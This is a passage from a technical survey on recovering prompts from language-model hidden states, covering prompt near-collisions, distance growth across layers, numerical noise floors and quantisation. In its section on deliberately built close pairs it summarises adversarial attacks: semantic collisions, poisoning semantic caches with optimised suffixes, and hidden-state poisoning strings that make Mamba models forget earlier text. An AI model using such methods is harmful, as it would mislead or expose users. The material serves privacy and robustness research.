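Pasten and colleagues gave several models a sequence of 190 zeros and then changed some of the zeros at random, 100 times for each number of changes. With one change, every model always predicted the same next token as for the original sequence, and with nine changes, most models still always did. Changes had the most effect near the end of the sequence and almost none near the beginning.

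A more practical experiment used 100 pairs of prompts containing Python functions. The prompts in each pair differed by a single token, such as "for" in place of "=", which introduced a syntax error. The task was to determine whether the code would compile. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave different answers to the two prompts in 21% of the pairs, and Phi-4 did so in none.

Both experiments measured the models' predictions, which can stay the same even when the hidden states differ.

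### Different prompts with the same answer

Nikolaou and colleagues also measured the distances between prompts with the same answer. They wrote translation exercises and sums with different separators between question and answer, such as an arrow or a colon. They then compared the states at the final separator across about 140,000 pairs. They also took 10,000 Wikipedia passages of 50 tokens and ended each with "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", so the next word was always "dog". The table gives the smallest final-layer distances alongside those from the main sample.

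| Prompt set | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sample | 0.62 | 1.27 | 9.02 |
| Translation, different separators | 4.20 | 2.35 | 17.33 |
| Sums, different separators | 8.25 | 4.36 | 37.26 |
| Different passages, same ending | 6.23 | 3.49 | 18.91 |

The minimum over a larger set of pairs tends to be smaller, and the main sample has 5 billion pairs while the fox test has about 50 million. The higher minima in the fox test therefore don't mean that having the same answer pushes two states apart.

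The fox test is the more demanding of the two. Changing the separator changes the last token, which directly affects the final state. In the fox test, all the prompts end in the same dozen or so tokens, and the model can predict "dog" without using the passage. The final states still carry enough information about the passages to be several units apart. This calls for caution about the syntax-error experiment, since a model may not use a difference that is still present in its state.

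### Interchangeable and rare tokens

The close pairs in the last few sections mostly share their final tokens. In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) studied pairs that share the preceding context but differ in the final token. They put pairs such as "their" and "there", "1847" and "1851", or "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen" into the same template sentences and compared the states at the swapped word. Because attention is causal, the state at that word is the same as the last-token state of the sentence cut off right after it.

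In a Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters, the average distance was near zero in most layers and grew only in the last few. Numbers stayed close even in the final layer. Jaiswal and colleagues call this contextual collapse. They show the distances only as colours on a heat map, so "near zero" can't be compared with a numerical tolerance. Their account is also inconsistent about whether the experiment used 150 or 250 templates.

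Their explanation is that attention can't separate the two tokens when their contexts are identical, so most of the difference has to come from the embeddings, which may be poor for rare tokens. In 200 billion tokens of training text, they expect the rarest tokens to appear about 1,700 times and the most common more than a billion times. The embeddings of rare tokens remain short and noisy, and two short vectors cannot be far apart. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, since "their" and "there" are both common.

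Jaiswal and colleagues' measurements suggest that the middle layers preserve some of the distinction between two tokens, although they also argue that the model permanently loses it there. The two sentences are identical before the swapped word, so the states at all earlier positions are the same. If the states at the swapped word had become identical too, no later layer could have separated them. The distance between them grows in the last few layers, so some difference must have survived.

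These pairs concern someone inverting a model more immediately than trailing newlines do, because a position-by-position search may have to distinguish "1847" from "1851" after the same prefix. The exhaustive search over ten prefixes covered every such choice between single tokens and found no collisions, but ten prefixes can't represent all the contexts in which two tokens might be interchangeable.

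### The effect of prompt length

The results on repeated tokens and small edits suggest that longer prompts are harder to tell apart, but measurements on ordinary text appear to conflict on this point. Nikolaou and colleagues plotted the distances between prompts against prompt length for GPT-2 small and a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters. The minimum, average and maximum distances increased with length for short prompts and then levelled off.

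Von Strauss compared the final-layer states of Llama and Qwen models at seven prompt lengths from 16 to 512 tokens. The first-percentile nearest-neighbour distance, divided by the average norm of the state vectors, was fairly stable across these lengths. But a second measure, how far the state moved per changed token, fell as the prompts grew longer, especially in larger models.

This second measure is the distance between two states divided by the number of positions at which their prompts differ. Von Strauss calculated it for 50,000 random pairs at a time and again reported the first percentile. Two unrelated texts differ at nearly every position, so for most random pairs the divisor is close to the length of the prompt. The movement per changed token can therefore fall as prompts get longer even if the states are no closer together. If two prompts differ at every position and their states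 are 10 apart, it is 10/16 = 0.63 for prompts of 16 tokens and 10/512 = 0.02 for prompts of 512.

The two findings are therefore compatible, and the plateau alone would produce much of the fall von Strauss observed. He interprets the fall to mean that a fixed edit has less effect in a longer prompt. This may well be true, and the continuity theorem gives it some support, but very few random pairs of texts differ by only a small edit.

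Counting changed positions can also exaggerate the size of an edit. Inserting a word at the start of a prompt shifts every later token, so nearly all the positions count as changed. A more direct test would be to replace one token at a fixed distance from the start, vary the length of the text after it, and measure how far the last-token state moves.

### Close pairs built on purpose

The closest pairs from ordinary text are nearly identical strings. Some of the differences have no practical effect, such as an extra newline in a settings file, but others matter, such as a changed year, a different drug name or a syntax error. These pairs do not support the common claim that near-matches differ in meaning from the true prompt.

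Random sampling is a poor way to look for unrelated strings with similar states. If such pairs exist, they may consist of gibberish that no corpus contains, but an optimiser might still find them. Several groups have used optimisers to make unrelated texts look alike to a model, though most did not try to match its hidden states.

In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) attacked models that judge whether two texts are related. Their search replaces each word with a weighted mixture of all words in the vocabulary and uses gradients to adjust the weights. It then picks real words from left to right, keeping several promising partial strings at each step, and repeats the process from the result.

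The target model assigned an average probability of 97% to the constructed texts being paraphrases of the originals. For a question about whether cannabis oil cures cancer, the constructed text began "Pay off your mortgage" and continued with mostly disconnected words. In another task, a model that suggests replies in a conversation ranked the constructed text first 99% of the time. This fell to 86% when Song and colleagues required more natural language.

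These texts matched a similarity score or a ranking, which is much easier to match than a hidden state. A score is a single number, and many very different vectors can produce the same one. The results show that a model can wrongly rate unrelated texts as similar, but not that the texts have similar internal states.

*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) applies the idea to semantic caches, which save a model's answers and reuse them for similar prompts. The attacker adds a suffix to an unrelated prompt so that the cache matches it to someone else's prompt. A search based on GCG chooses the suffix by comparing sentence embeddings, which represent each text as a single vector. The attack therefore matches vectors and not just scores, but it needs only enough cosine similarity for the cache to reuse an answer. The search also accepts some loss of similarity to make the text more fluent.

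The closest match to internal states comes from Mamba models, which carry a running state forward and update it with each token instead of looking back at earlier tokens through attention. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) describes a search for a short string that makes the model forget the text before it. The search builds a six-token string. At each step, it tries 1,000 random tokens and keeps the one that brings the first-layer state after the text and the string closest to the first-layer state after the string alone.

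The best of 100 runs reached a cosine similarity of 0.997. If the two states have equal length, they are still about 8% of that length apart, so they count as a near-collision only under a loose tolerance. The strings were mostly unreadable. The attack relies on Mamba's running state fading, since each of the six tokens can weaken what remains of the earlier text. In a transformer, the last position can still attend to that text directly, so there is no reason to expect the same method to work as well.

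None of these attacks was designed to minimise the distance between the last-token states of two unrelated prompts in a transformer. A search for the prompt behind a given state does minimise this distance, so its wrong answers are a better place to look for unrelated near-collisions than another random sample of text, provided someone runs them through the model and measures the distance again.

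## How layer depth changes the distances

The distance between two prompts' activations is hard to interpret without knowing the layer. In a sample of 100,000 prompts, the two closest last-token states of Llama-3.1-8B were about 600 times further apart after the last layer than after the first. This growth comes partly from how information reaches the last position and partly from the vectors getting longer.

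### The embedding layer

Before the first layer of a model with rotary position encoding, the vector at each position is just the token's embedding, so all prompts that end in " sat" have the same last-token vector. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding, so its prompts must also have the same length to collide. These exact collisions are trivial because no information from the rest of the prompt has reached the last position yet.

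When two prompts end in the same token, very small distances between their last-position activations are normal in the early layers. Both activations include the same token embedding, which adds nothing to the distance, so differences enter only through attention, starting in the first layer. There, attention adds a weighted mix of information from the other tokens' embeddings, and two long texts full of common words can produce similar mixes. From the second layer on, the other positions also contain some information from their own contexts, so the last position can receive more varied information.

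The tests by Nikolaou and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B show how much the last token matters. The table gives the smallest distance in each set of prompts.

| Prompt set | Last tokens | Layer 1 | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main sample | often the same | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Different passages, same ending | the same | 0.046 | 0.733 | 6.227 |
| Translation, different separators | different | 0.694 | 1.632 | 4.202 |
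| Sums, different separators | different | 0.789 | 2.126 | 8.245 |

After the first layer, the closest translation prompts are 15 times as far apart as the closest prompts with the same ending. By the last layer, the closest translation prompts are nearer to each other than the closest prompts with the same ending. The minimum distance grows about 135-fold for prompts with the same ending but only sixfold for the translation prompts, which already differ in their embeddings.

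Which distance figures apply depends on the type of search. A position-by-position search compares candidates that share a prefix and differ in their last token, so it doesn't have to resolve distances as small as 0.001. A search for the whole string that produced a single early-layer state might have to resolve distances that small.

### Minimum distances in other models

The minimum distance also rises with depth in the other models that Nikolaou and colleagues tested. They ran the two largest with weights rounded to 4 bits.

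| Model | Layer 1 | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The paper gives two last-layer minima for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.620 and 1.274, without explaining the difference. The larger one matches the Mistral figure in the table above, so it may have been entered in the wrong row, but the two values could also come from different samples or number formats. The trend with depth holds either way, since both values are hundreds of times the first-layer minimum.

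Nikolaou and colleagues give figures for all 12 layers of GPT-2 small from their test of 1,000 possible next tokens after each of 100 prompts. Besides the smallest distance between states, they measured two properties of the cloud formed by each prompt's 1,000 states. Anisotropy is the share of the cloud's variation that lies along a single direction. Intrinsic dimension is an estimate of how many coordinates are needed to describe the cloud locally, which can be far fewer than the 768 in each state. The table shows averages over the 100 prompts for six of the layers.

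| Layer | Smallest distance | Anisotropy | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.85 | 0.090 | 20.8 |
| 3 | 2.06 | 0.071 | 16.8 |
| 6 | 2.50 | 0.090 | 17.7 |
| 9 | 3.03 | 0.082 | 16.0 |
| 11 | 3.92 | 0.090 | 15.6 |
| 12 | 4.64 | 0.288 | 16.4 |

The smallest distance increases at every layer, but only 2.5-fold overall. This fits the explanation about last tokens, because all 1,000 strings end in different tokens, so their activations already differ at the start.

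Nikolaou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 across layers between anisotropy and the smallest distance, and suggest that anisotropy may even help keep prompts apart. Without layer 12, the correlation falls to about 0.43, which is weak evidence with only 11 points. The correlation between intrinsic dimension and distance is −0.60, but distance rises at every layer, so anything that tends to fall with depth would correlate negatively with it.

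### Why the vectors get longer

Most current language models are pre-norm, which means that each layer reads a normalised copy of the vector at a position and adds its output to the original, unnormalised vector. As a result, the vector grows longer with depth, which *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes as well known.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple argument for why activation vectors get longer with depth. If each layer adds a vector of length 1 in an independent random direction, the expected squared length of the sum after L layers is L, so its length is about √L, or 5.7 after 32 layers. Growth is faster if the added vectors point the same way. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that they roughly do early in training, when the length can grow almost in proportion to the number of layers.

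The distance between two prompts can grow for the same reason. If each layer's contributions to the two prompts differ by 0.1, again in unrelated directions, their states are about 0.1 × √L apart after L layers. The length grows at the same rate, so the ratio of distance to length stays at 0.1.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of a layer's contribution, relative to the vector it is added to, drops sharply near the middle of the model and stays small until the last few layers. Neighbouring layers in the second half should therefore give similar relative distances, except perhaps the last few.

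### Raw and relative distance

Relative distance is the distance between two states divided by the typical length of a state at that layer. Suppose two prompts have the states (3, 4) and (3, 4.1) at an early layer, and (30, 40) and (30, 41) at a late layer. The distance between them grows from 0.1 to 1, but the relative distance is about 0.02 at both layers because the states are also ten times longer at the late layer.

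| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the first state | 5 | 50 |
| Raw distance | 0.1 | 1 |
| Relative distance | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| First state, scaled to length 1 | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| Second state, scaled to length 1 | (0.59, 0.81) | (0.59, 0.81) |

The raw distance has increased tenfold, but the next layer receives the same two normalised vectors in both cases. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that in pre-norm models generally, the next layer's computation depends far more on a vector's direction than on its length. A search with a tolerance of 0.3 at every layer would match the two prompts at the early layer but not at the late one, although the model distinguishes them equally well at both.

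Relative distance can also fall while raw distance stays the same. If a layer adds the same large vector to both states, they become longer without moving apart. (A large shared component also inflates cosine similarity.)

To separate these effects, von Strauss divided the first-percentile nearest-neighbour distance at each layer by the average length of the states there. In the Llama and Qwen models he tested, the raw distances grew with depth, but the relative distances stayed roughly level. Using the median length or a trimmed mean did not change this. At comparable depths, the Llama models generally had larger relative distances than the Qwen models. In a small GPT-2 that he trained from scratch, the relative distance in the last layer stayed close to 0.2 throughout training, so even the prompts hardest to separate typically had no neighbour closer than about a fifth of the average vector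 length.

Longer vectors may not explain all of the 600-fold rise in Llama-3.1-8B's minimum distance. The vectors would have to become about 600 times longer, and Nikolaou and colleagues do not report their lengths. The minimum also depends on a single pair of prompts, so it could rise relative to the vectors' length while the first percentile stayed level.

Raw distance is still the right measure when applying the half-margin rule to noise of a fixed size. Von Strauss makes the same distinction and uses relative distance to judge how well the model separates prompts, independently of scale.

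### Near-collisions by layer

Von Strauss also counted near-collisions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same three tolerances at every layer. He presents the fractions as a heat map without exact figures.

| Tolerance | Early layers | Middle and late layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | some pairs | none visible |
| 0.0001 | essentially none | essentially none |
| 0.000001 | essentially none | essentially none |

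These results agree with the minima for the base version of the model. The minimum after the first layer, 0.001, is within the loosest tolerance but not the other two, and the middle-layer minimum, 0.129, exceeds all three. Rounding the activations to 4 bits, however, produces near-collisions at all depths, most of them in the final third of the layers.

A fixed tolerance makes the test stricter in deeper layers, where activation vectors are longer. A distance of 0.01 is 1% of the length of a vector of length 1, but only 0.01% of a vector of length 100. Near-collisions may therefore disappear by mid-depth partly because the vectors are longer. Counting them at a fixed relative distance, such as 0.1% of the average vector length at each layer, would show how much of the drop is due to length.

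The strictest tolerance, 0.000001, adds little to a test for exact equality. Von Strauss ran the models in bf16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers around 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. Two states that differ by one such step in a single coordinate are much further apart than the tolerance allows.

### Whether depth makes recovery harder

If relative distances stay roughly constant with depth, activations at a deep layer should in principle identify the prompt about as well as those at a shallow layer. Searching for the prompt could still be harder from a deep layer, because each trial runs through more layers and gradients must pass back through them.

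Nikolaou and colleagues timed SIPIT at different layers of GPT-2 small on prompts of 20 to 200 tokens. The run time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last. Testing a candidate at layer 12 takes 12 times as much layer computation as at layer 1, so they suggest that the search needs fewer attempts at deeper layers, where states contain more information. The small increase may also be partly because SIPIT ranks the whole vocabulary each time it updates its proxy vector, which takes the same time at every layer. Counting the candidates tried at each layer would show whether deeper layers do need fewer attempts.

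Depth matters much more to methods that optimise the whole prompt at once. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tried to recover 479 short prompts from the states at every position in Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers. They developed two methods:

- Embedding Recovery adjusts a proxy vector for each position until the states match the target, and then picks the real token with the most similar embedding.
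- Token Basis Selection builds each proxy vector from 4,096 fixed directions and adjusts the weights on those directions, which keeps the gradients to a manageable size.

| Layer | Method | Prompts recovered exactly | Token overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Embedding Recovery | 53% | 88 |
| 8 | Embedding Recovery | 6% | 88 |
| 8 | Token Basis Selection | 48% | 83 |
| 16 | Token Basis Selection | 32% | 69 |
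| 24 | Token Basis Selection | 27% | 75 |
| 32 | Token Basis Selection | 4% | 56 |

Exact recovery falls with depth, but much of the difficulty comes from the search. At layer 8, changing the search method raised exact recovery from 6% to 48% with the same kind of target. Dong and colleagues report that gradients at this layer reached about 10^12 under Embedding Recovery, and they attribute the method's failure to these exploding gradients.

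Dong and colleagues also argue that deep states contain fewer features of the input text. But in their results, token overlap is higher at layer 24 than at layer 16, which is a reason to doubt this. The model computes the layer 24 states entirely from the layer 16 states, so layer 24 cannot contain information about the prompt that layer 16 lacks. The higher overlap must therefore come from the optimisation. They suspect this too, because progress stopped after about 20,000 steps at layer 16 but continued until about 30,000 at layer 24. They also used a higher learning rate for deeper layers, so the table does not isolate the effect of depth.

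The choice of model can matter as much as the layer. At the middle layer, Dong and colleagues recovered 64% of a set of long coding prompts exactly from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but none of the long prompts they tried on Llama-3-8B. They suspect that a bias term in Qwen's attention causes the difference but have not tested this.

The comparison of distance measures was also inconclusive. Matching by cosine similarity worked best for Llama-3-8B, which would be expected if later layers mostly ignore vector length. For Qwen2.5-Coder, mean squared error gave more exact recoveries than cosine similarity on the same coding prompts (64% against 45%), though both figures are very uncertain.

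### Similar tokens and equivalent code

Some research suggests that similar tokens become harder to tell apart in deeper layers, which seems to conflict with distances that grow. In *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity*, Gerasimov, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) collected 1,668 occurrences each of "is", "are", "was" and "were". At each layer of a Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters, they trained a simple classifier to identify the word from its value vector (the projection of the hidden state that attention averages). In the later layers, the classifier was much less accurate than it was for a modified model that can draw on all earlier layers.

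This is compatible with growing distances for two reasons. First, a projection can lose distinctions that the full state still contains, and Gerasimov and colleagues call their evidence on hidden states mixed. Second, the classifier has to separate the words with the same linear rule in every context. The states for "was" and "were" can be far apart after one prefix even if no single rule works for all prefixes, and only the distance after that prefix matters for a search where the prefix is known.

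Prompts that mean the same but end in different tokens follow another pattern. In *TOKDRIFT*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) rewrote Java and Python code in ways that change its tokens but not what it does. For example, adding a space after the dot in ".factorial" replaces the tokens ".factor" and "ial" with "." and " factorial". They compared Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's states at the last token of each altered stretch.

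The cosine similarity was close to 0 at the input, where the two versions usually have unrelated embeddings. For most kinds of rewrite, it rose in the middle layers, stayed high, and fell again at the last layer. It stayed low in the middle layers when the rewrite involved a space inside an empty pair of brackets or between a closing bracket and a full stop. Similarly, Jaiswal and colleagues' pairs of interchangeable words separated clearly only in the last few layers.

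In a search with a middle-layer target, differently formatted versions of the same code are therefore likely to be among the closer wrong candidates. It is unknown whether they are near-collisions, because Li and colleagues don't report distances or the similarity between unrelated pieces of code at the same layers. The model does retain some of the difference, since the correctness of its output flipped in about 6% of the cases where spacing changes altered the input.

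### What to report

A report of a distance needs to include the layer, the typical length of a state at that layer, and both the raw and the relative distance.

Layer numbers are ambiguous. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) describes the usual output of model software, a list in which entry 0 is the embedding output and the last entry is the final state. For Llama-3.1-8B, this list has 33 entries. "Layer 16" means entry 16 to someone who uses the list's numbering, but entry 17 to someone who numbers the layers themselves from zero.

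In the Transformers library, the last hidden state returned for GPT-2 and Llama has passed through the model's final normalisation, but the earlier ones have not. This step may partly explain a sudden change at the last layer, such as the jump in GPT-2's anisotropy from 0.090 to 0.288, so a report should state whether the last hidden state includes it.

It also helps to state whether the two strings end in the same token, and whether a distance taken from a sample is the minimum or a percentile. An entry for an invented pair might read: "Layer 16 of 32, counting the embedding output as 0; average state length 10; raw distance 0.13; relative distance 0.013; same last token."

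## Measuring numerical noise

Running the same token string through a model twice can give slightly different hidden states. The noise floor is how far a single string's state moves between runs, machines or number formats. A search can't reliably separate two strings whose states are closer together than this, so a distance between prompts is hard to use until someone has measured the noise in the same layer.

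### Rounding error

Computers round each number they store to a fixed count of significant binary digits. Language models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of sizes but keeps few digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012. A 32-bit float stores it with an error of about 0.00000004, while bfloat16 and float16, the other common 16-bit format, both round it to 1.

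Rounding changes a number by at most a fixed fraction of its size. If every coordinate of a vector is off by at most 1/256 of its size, the vector is off by at most 1/256 of its length.

| Format | Stored fraction bits | Largest relative error | Vector length at which the error can reach 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 23 | 2^−24, or 0.00000006 | 8,400 |
| float16 | 10 | 2^−11, or 0.0005 | 1.0 |
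| bfloat16 | 7 | 2^−8, or 0.004 | 0.13 |

The last column uses the closest pair of prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, whose first-layer states were 0.001 apart. By the half-margin rule, a search at that separation can tolerate a disturbance of less than 0.0005. Rounding to bfloat16 can move a vector by 0.0005 once the vector is longer than 0.0005 × 256 = 0.128.

This is the worst case, in which every coordinate has the largest possible error. Typical errors are smaller. Rounding a vector with many coordinates to bfloat16 once typically moves it by about 0.15% of its length, so the error reaches 0.0005 at a length of about 0.33. But a model rounds after nearly every operation, and later operations carry the errors forward.

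### Why the error changes between runs

If rounding always gave the same error, the true string would still reproduce its target exactly. But the error varies, because a rounded sum depends on the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, where the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, just enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again.

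A GPU splits a long sum into parts, adds up the parts in parallel and combines the results. How it splits the sum depends on the shape of the data and on the kernel, the small program that carries out the operation.

A server can return different results for the same prompt mainly because its load varies, so it processes the prompt in batches of different sizes. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave this explanation in a September 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025). The company disputed the common view that the variation comes from parallel threads finishing in an unpredictable order. It argued that a typical forward pass contains no operation whose result depends on which thread finishes first.

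In a small test, *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) reran Qwen3-4B with the same batches of eight and got identical answer scores on all 11 questions tried. Switching from batches of eight to single prompts changed the scores on 225 questions by a median of 0.25 and a maximum of 1.75. A searcher who reruns the same script on the same machine may therefore measure a noise floor of zero, and then find that a target from someone else's server never matches.

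Other changes have similar or larger effects. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) measured several of them on 500 prompts with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows the largest change in any logit (the model's raw score for a possible next token), averaged over prompts.

| Change | Largest logit change | Prompts whose top token changed |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size from 1 to 50, in bfloat16 | 0.28 | 1.0% |
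| Weights in an 8-bit floating-point format | 0.97 | 4.4% |
| Eager attention, in bfloat16 | 2.08 | 8.0% |

Eager attention is a plain implementation that rounds the attention weights to bfloat16 before using them. Interpretability researchers often choose it because it lets them inspect those weights, so they may unknowingly add noise to a search. Switching from the Hugging Face library to vLLM, a faster program for running models, changed the next-token probabilities slightly more than switching from 32-bit floats to bfloat16 did.

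Generated text is a poor check for numerical noise. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that changing the software shifted the tokens' log-probabilities even where the chosen tokens stayed the same.

### Cached and fresh states

A target may also come from text generation, in which the model processes one token at a time and caches the keys and values that attention needs from earlier positions. A searcher usually runs a whole candidate string in one pass. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but they use different kernels and round differently.

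*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks that a provider has run the promised model by comparing cached states with fresh ones. Errors rose moderately with position in the text, because later tokens depend on more cached values. *MarginGate* (2026) compared cached values from runs with different batch sizes. The deviation in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B stayed flat until the two runs chose different tokens, then jumped more than 40-fold. A sudden jump like this means the strings have diverged, so the positions from there on don't belong in a measurement of noise.

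*The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) reports much larger differences between cached and fresh states in float16. After the first layer, their cosine similarity was 0.49 for Llama-2 and 0.015 for Mistral, so the Mistral states were almost at right angles. Rounding errors of one part in 2,000 can't plausibly cause this in one layer. A mismatch in the comparison, such as using states from different positions, seems more likely. Cosines this low between two runs of the same string are a reason to check for a bug before attributing the difference to noise.

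### How large the noise is

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) measured the noise in hidden states directly. For a Gemma model in bfloat16, changing the batch size moved the state by a median of 0.49% of its length. Switching from 32-bit floats to bfloat16 at a fixed batch size moved it by 0.44%. In float16, changing the batch size moved the states of a Llama and a Qwen model by 0.17% and 0.13%. In bfloat16, the figures for these two models were nearly eight times larger, at about 1.3% and 1.0%, as expected for a format with three fewer bits of precision.

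The states for batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 were all about equally far apart. Using roughly the right batch size therefore doesn't help, and a searcher has to match it exactly to remove this source of noise.

The relative noise did not grow with depth in that study, but the raw noise can grow because the vectors get longer. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared bfloat16 with float16 in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The average distance between the two versions of a state rose from 0.0021 at the first layer to 0.934 at the last but never exceeded 1.3% of the state's length.

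The last figure, 0.934, probably includes the model's final normalisation. According to the paper, this step multiplies the error by 3.4 and the output layer then multiplies it by 5, giving 4.63 in the logits. These numbers are consistent only if 0.934 is the error after normalisation, in which case the error before it would be about 0.27. A noise measurement can be compared with a margin only if both are taken before this step or both after it.

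The next table shows how long Llama-3.1-8B's state vectors would have to be for 1% noise to reach half the smallest distance found between prompts.

| Layer | Smallest distance | Half of it | Length at which 1% noise reaches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 0.129 | 0.065 | 6.5 |
| Last | 0.620 | 0.310 | 31 |

TinyLlama's error of 0.0021 was 0.39% of the length of its first-layer states, so those states had a length of about 0.5. If Llama-3.1-8B's first-layer states have a similar length, bfloat16 noise at that layer is several times too large for the closest pair to be told apart reliably.

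Most prompts are at much less risk, because the noise measured in these models is many times smaller than the relative distance of about 0.2 in von Strauss's small GPT-2. The risk is mostly in the few closest pairs, such as prompts that differ only by a trailing newline.

Medians also understate the noise that can sometimes affect a search. Ong and colleagues compared the 128 largest entries of last-layer states across GPUs, attention kernels and numbers of GPUs. In the worst case, the digits of comparable entries differed by an average of 6.3 units in the last place. One unit in bfloat16 is between 0.4% and 0.8% of the entry, so these entries differed by roughly 2.5% to 5% on average.

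Small entries were less stable than large ones. At the 2,048th generated token, 99.2% of the 64 largest entries had the same power of two in both runs, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096 entries. Some entries cancelled to exactly zero in one run but not in the other. Bit-for-bit equality is therefore not a workable test across different setups, though the smallest entries contribute little to the Euclidean distance.

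### Measuring the noise floor

Published figures can suggest what to expect, but the noise depends on the model and the setup. The measurement itself is simple:

1. Collect a few thousand strings that resemble the expected prompts in length and content. Save their token numbers, because converting text to tokens again can produce a different string.
2. Compute their states with the setup that will test the candidates. Keep the batch size and the padded length fixed.
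3. Recompute the states of the same strings with the setup that produced the target. If this is unknown, try each plausible combination of GPU, software, attention kernel, number format and batch size, with cached generation if the target came from generated text. If the target was rounded for storage, round these states in the same way.
4. Convert both sets of states to 32-bit floats and subtract them. Record the Euclidean distance for each string at the target's layer.
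5. Compare the largest distances with half the margin, using a margin measured in the setup that will test the candidates.

The fifth step doesn't require estimating the errors in the target and the candidates separately, because the measured distance already includes both. This works only if a candidate always produces the same state in the searcher's own setup, which is why the second step fixes the batch size.

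Even if none of 3,000 strings moves further than some distance, up to about one in 1,000 strings might still do so (at 95% confidence). The measured margin may also be too large, since a larger sample of prompts would probably contain a closer pair. A noise floor only just below half the measured margin is therefore not very reassuring.

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) used a similar procedure to verify that providers run a model correctly. They generated text with several acceptable setups and checked every token with vLLM on a single H200 GPU. One of their scores measures how much higher the checking model rated a different token than the generated one, given the same random seed, and is zero when the tokens agree. The table gives the 99.9th percentile of this score.

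| Setup that generated the text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| One H200, vLLM | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Four H200s, vLLM | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| One A100, vLLM | 0.12 | 4.02 |
| Four A100s, vLLM | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| One H200, Hugging Face | 0.12 | 5.24 |

The setup hardly affected the noise in Llama, but the noise in Qwen3-30B-A3B varied several-hundredfold between setups. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and a small numerical difference can change which ones it uses.

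Even Llama's scores had a long tail. At least 99% were zero, but about one in 100,000 was around 4. The tail is long partly because the score jumps when a token changes, so distances between hidden states may have a shorter tail.

Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results for Qwen because treating such a large difference as harmless would have hidden real faults. Similarly, if a search includes setups that could not have produced the target, the noise floor rises and wrong strings become harder to rule out.

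### Reducing the noise

More precise arithmetic helps if the searcher controls how the target is computed. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in 12 setups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In bfloat16, over 90% of its answers to a set of maths problems diverged at some point between setups, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit floats. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each multiplication. It kept the share of answers that diverged below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than running entirely in 32 bits.

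Running only the search at higher precision can't remove error that is already in the recorded target states. Ong and colleagues compared bfloat16 states with 32-bit states from the same model and prompts, and in every comparison the difference exceeded the limits they had set for 32-bit noise.

The alternative is to make the rounding errors the same on every run. Thinking Machines Lab published kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building them into SGLang, another program for running models. With these kernels, the true string gives the same state every time, so a search on matching hardware and software can have a noise floor of zero. The states are no more accurate than before.

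Results from these kernels still depend on the type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes a method that gives bit-identical results across GPU types by restricting all arithmetic to one standard operation. The method helps only if both the target and the candidates are computed with it.

### Rounding the weights

Two tests are called quantisation. One rounds the model's weights and the other rounds the hidden states, and they have different consequences for near-collisions.

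Suppose a toy model multiplies its input by a weight of 0.26, and two strings give inputs of 1.00 and 1.01. Their states are 0.2600 and 0.2626. Rounding the weight to 0.25 changes them to 0.2500 and 0.2525, which are still different. Rounding the original states to the nearest 0.05 instead makes both 0.25.

Rounding the weights (quantisation) produces a different model whose states can still take finely spaced values. Nikolaou and colleagues tested models quantised to a 4-bit floating-point format (FP4) and to 8-bit integers (INT8) and found no collisions. They conclude that quantisation more than doubles the minimum distance between last-layer states. Their figures support this for INT8, but for FP4 they support it only in Phi-4-mini.

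| Model | 32-bit minimum | FP4 minimum | FP4 ratio | INT8 minimum | INT8 ratio |
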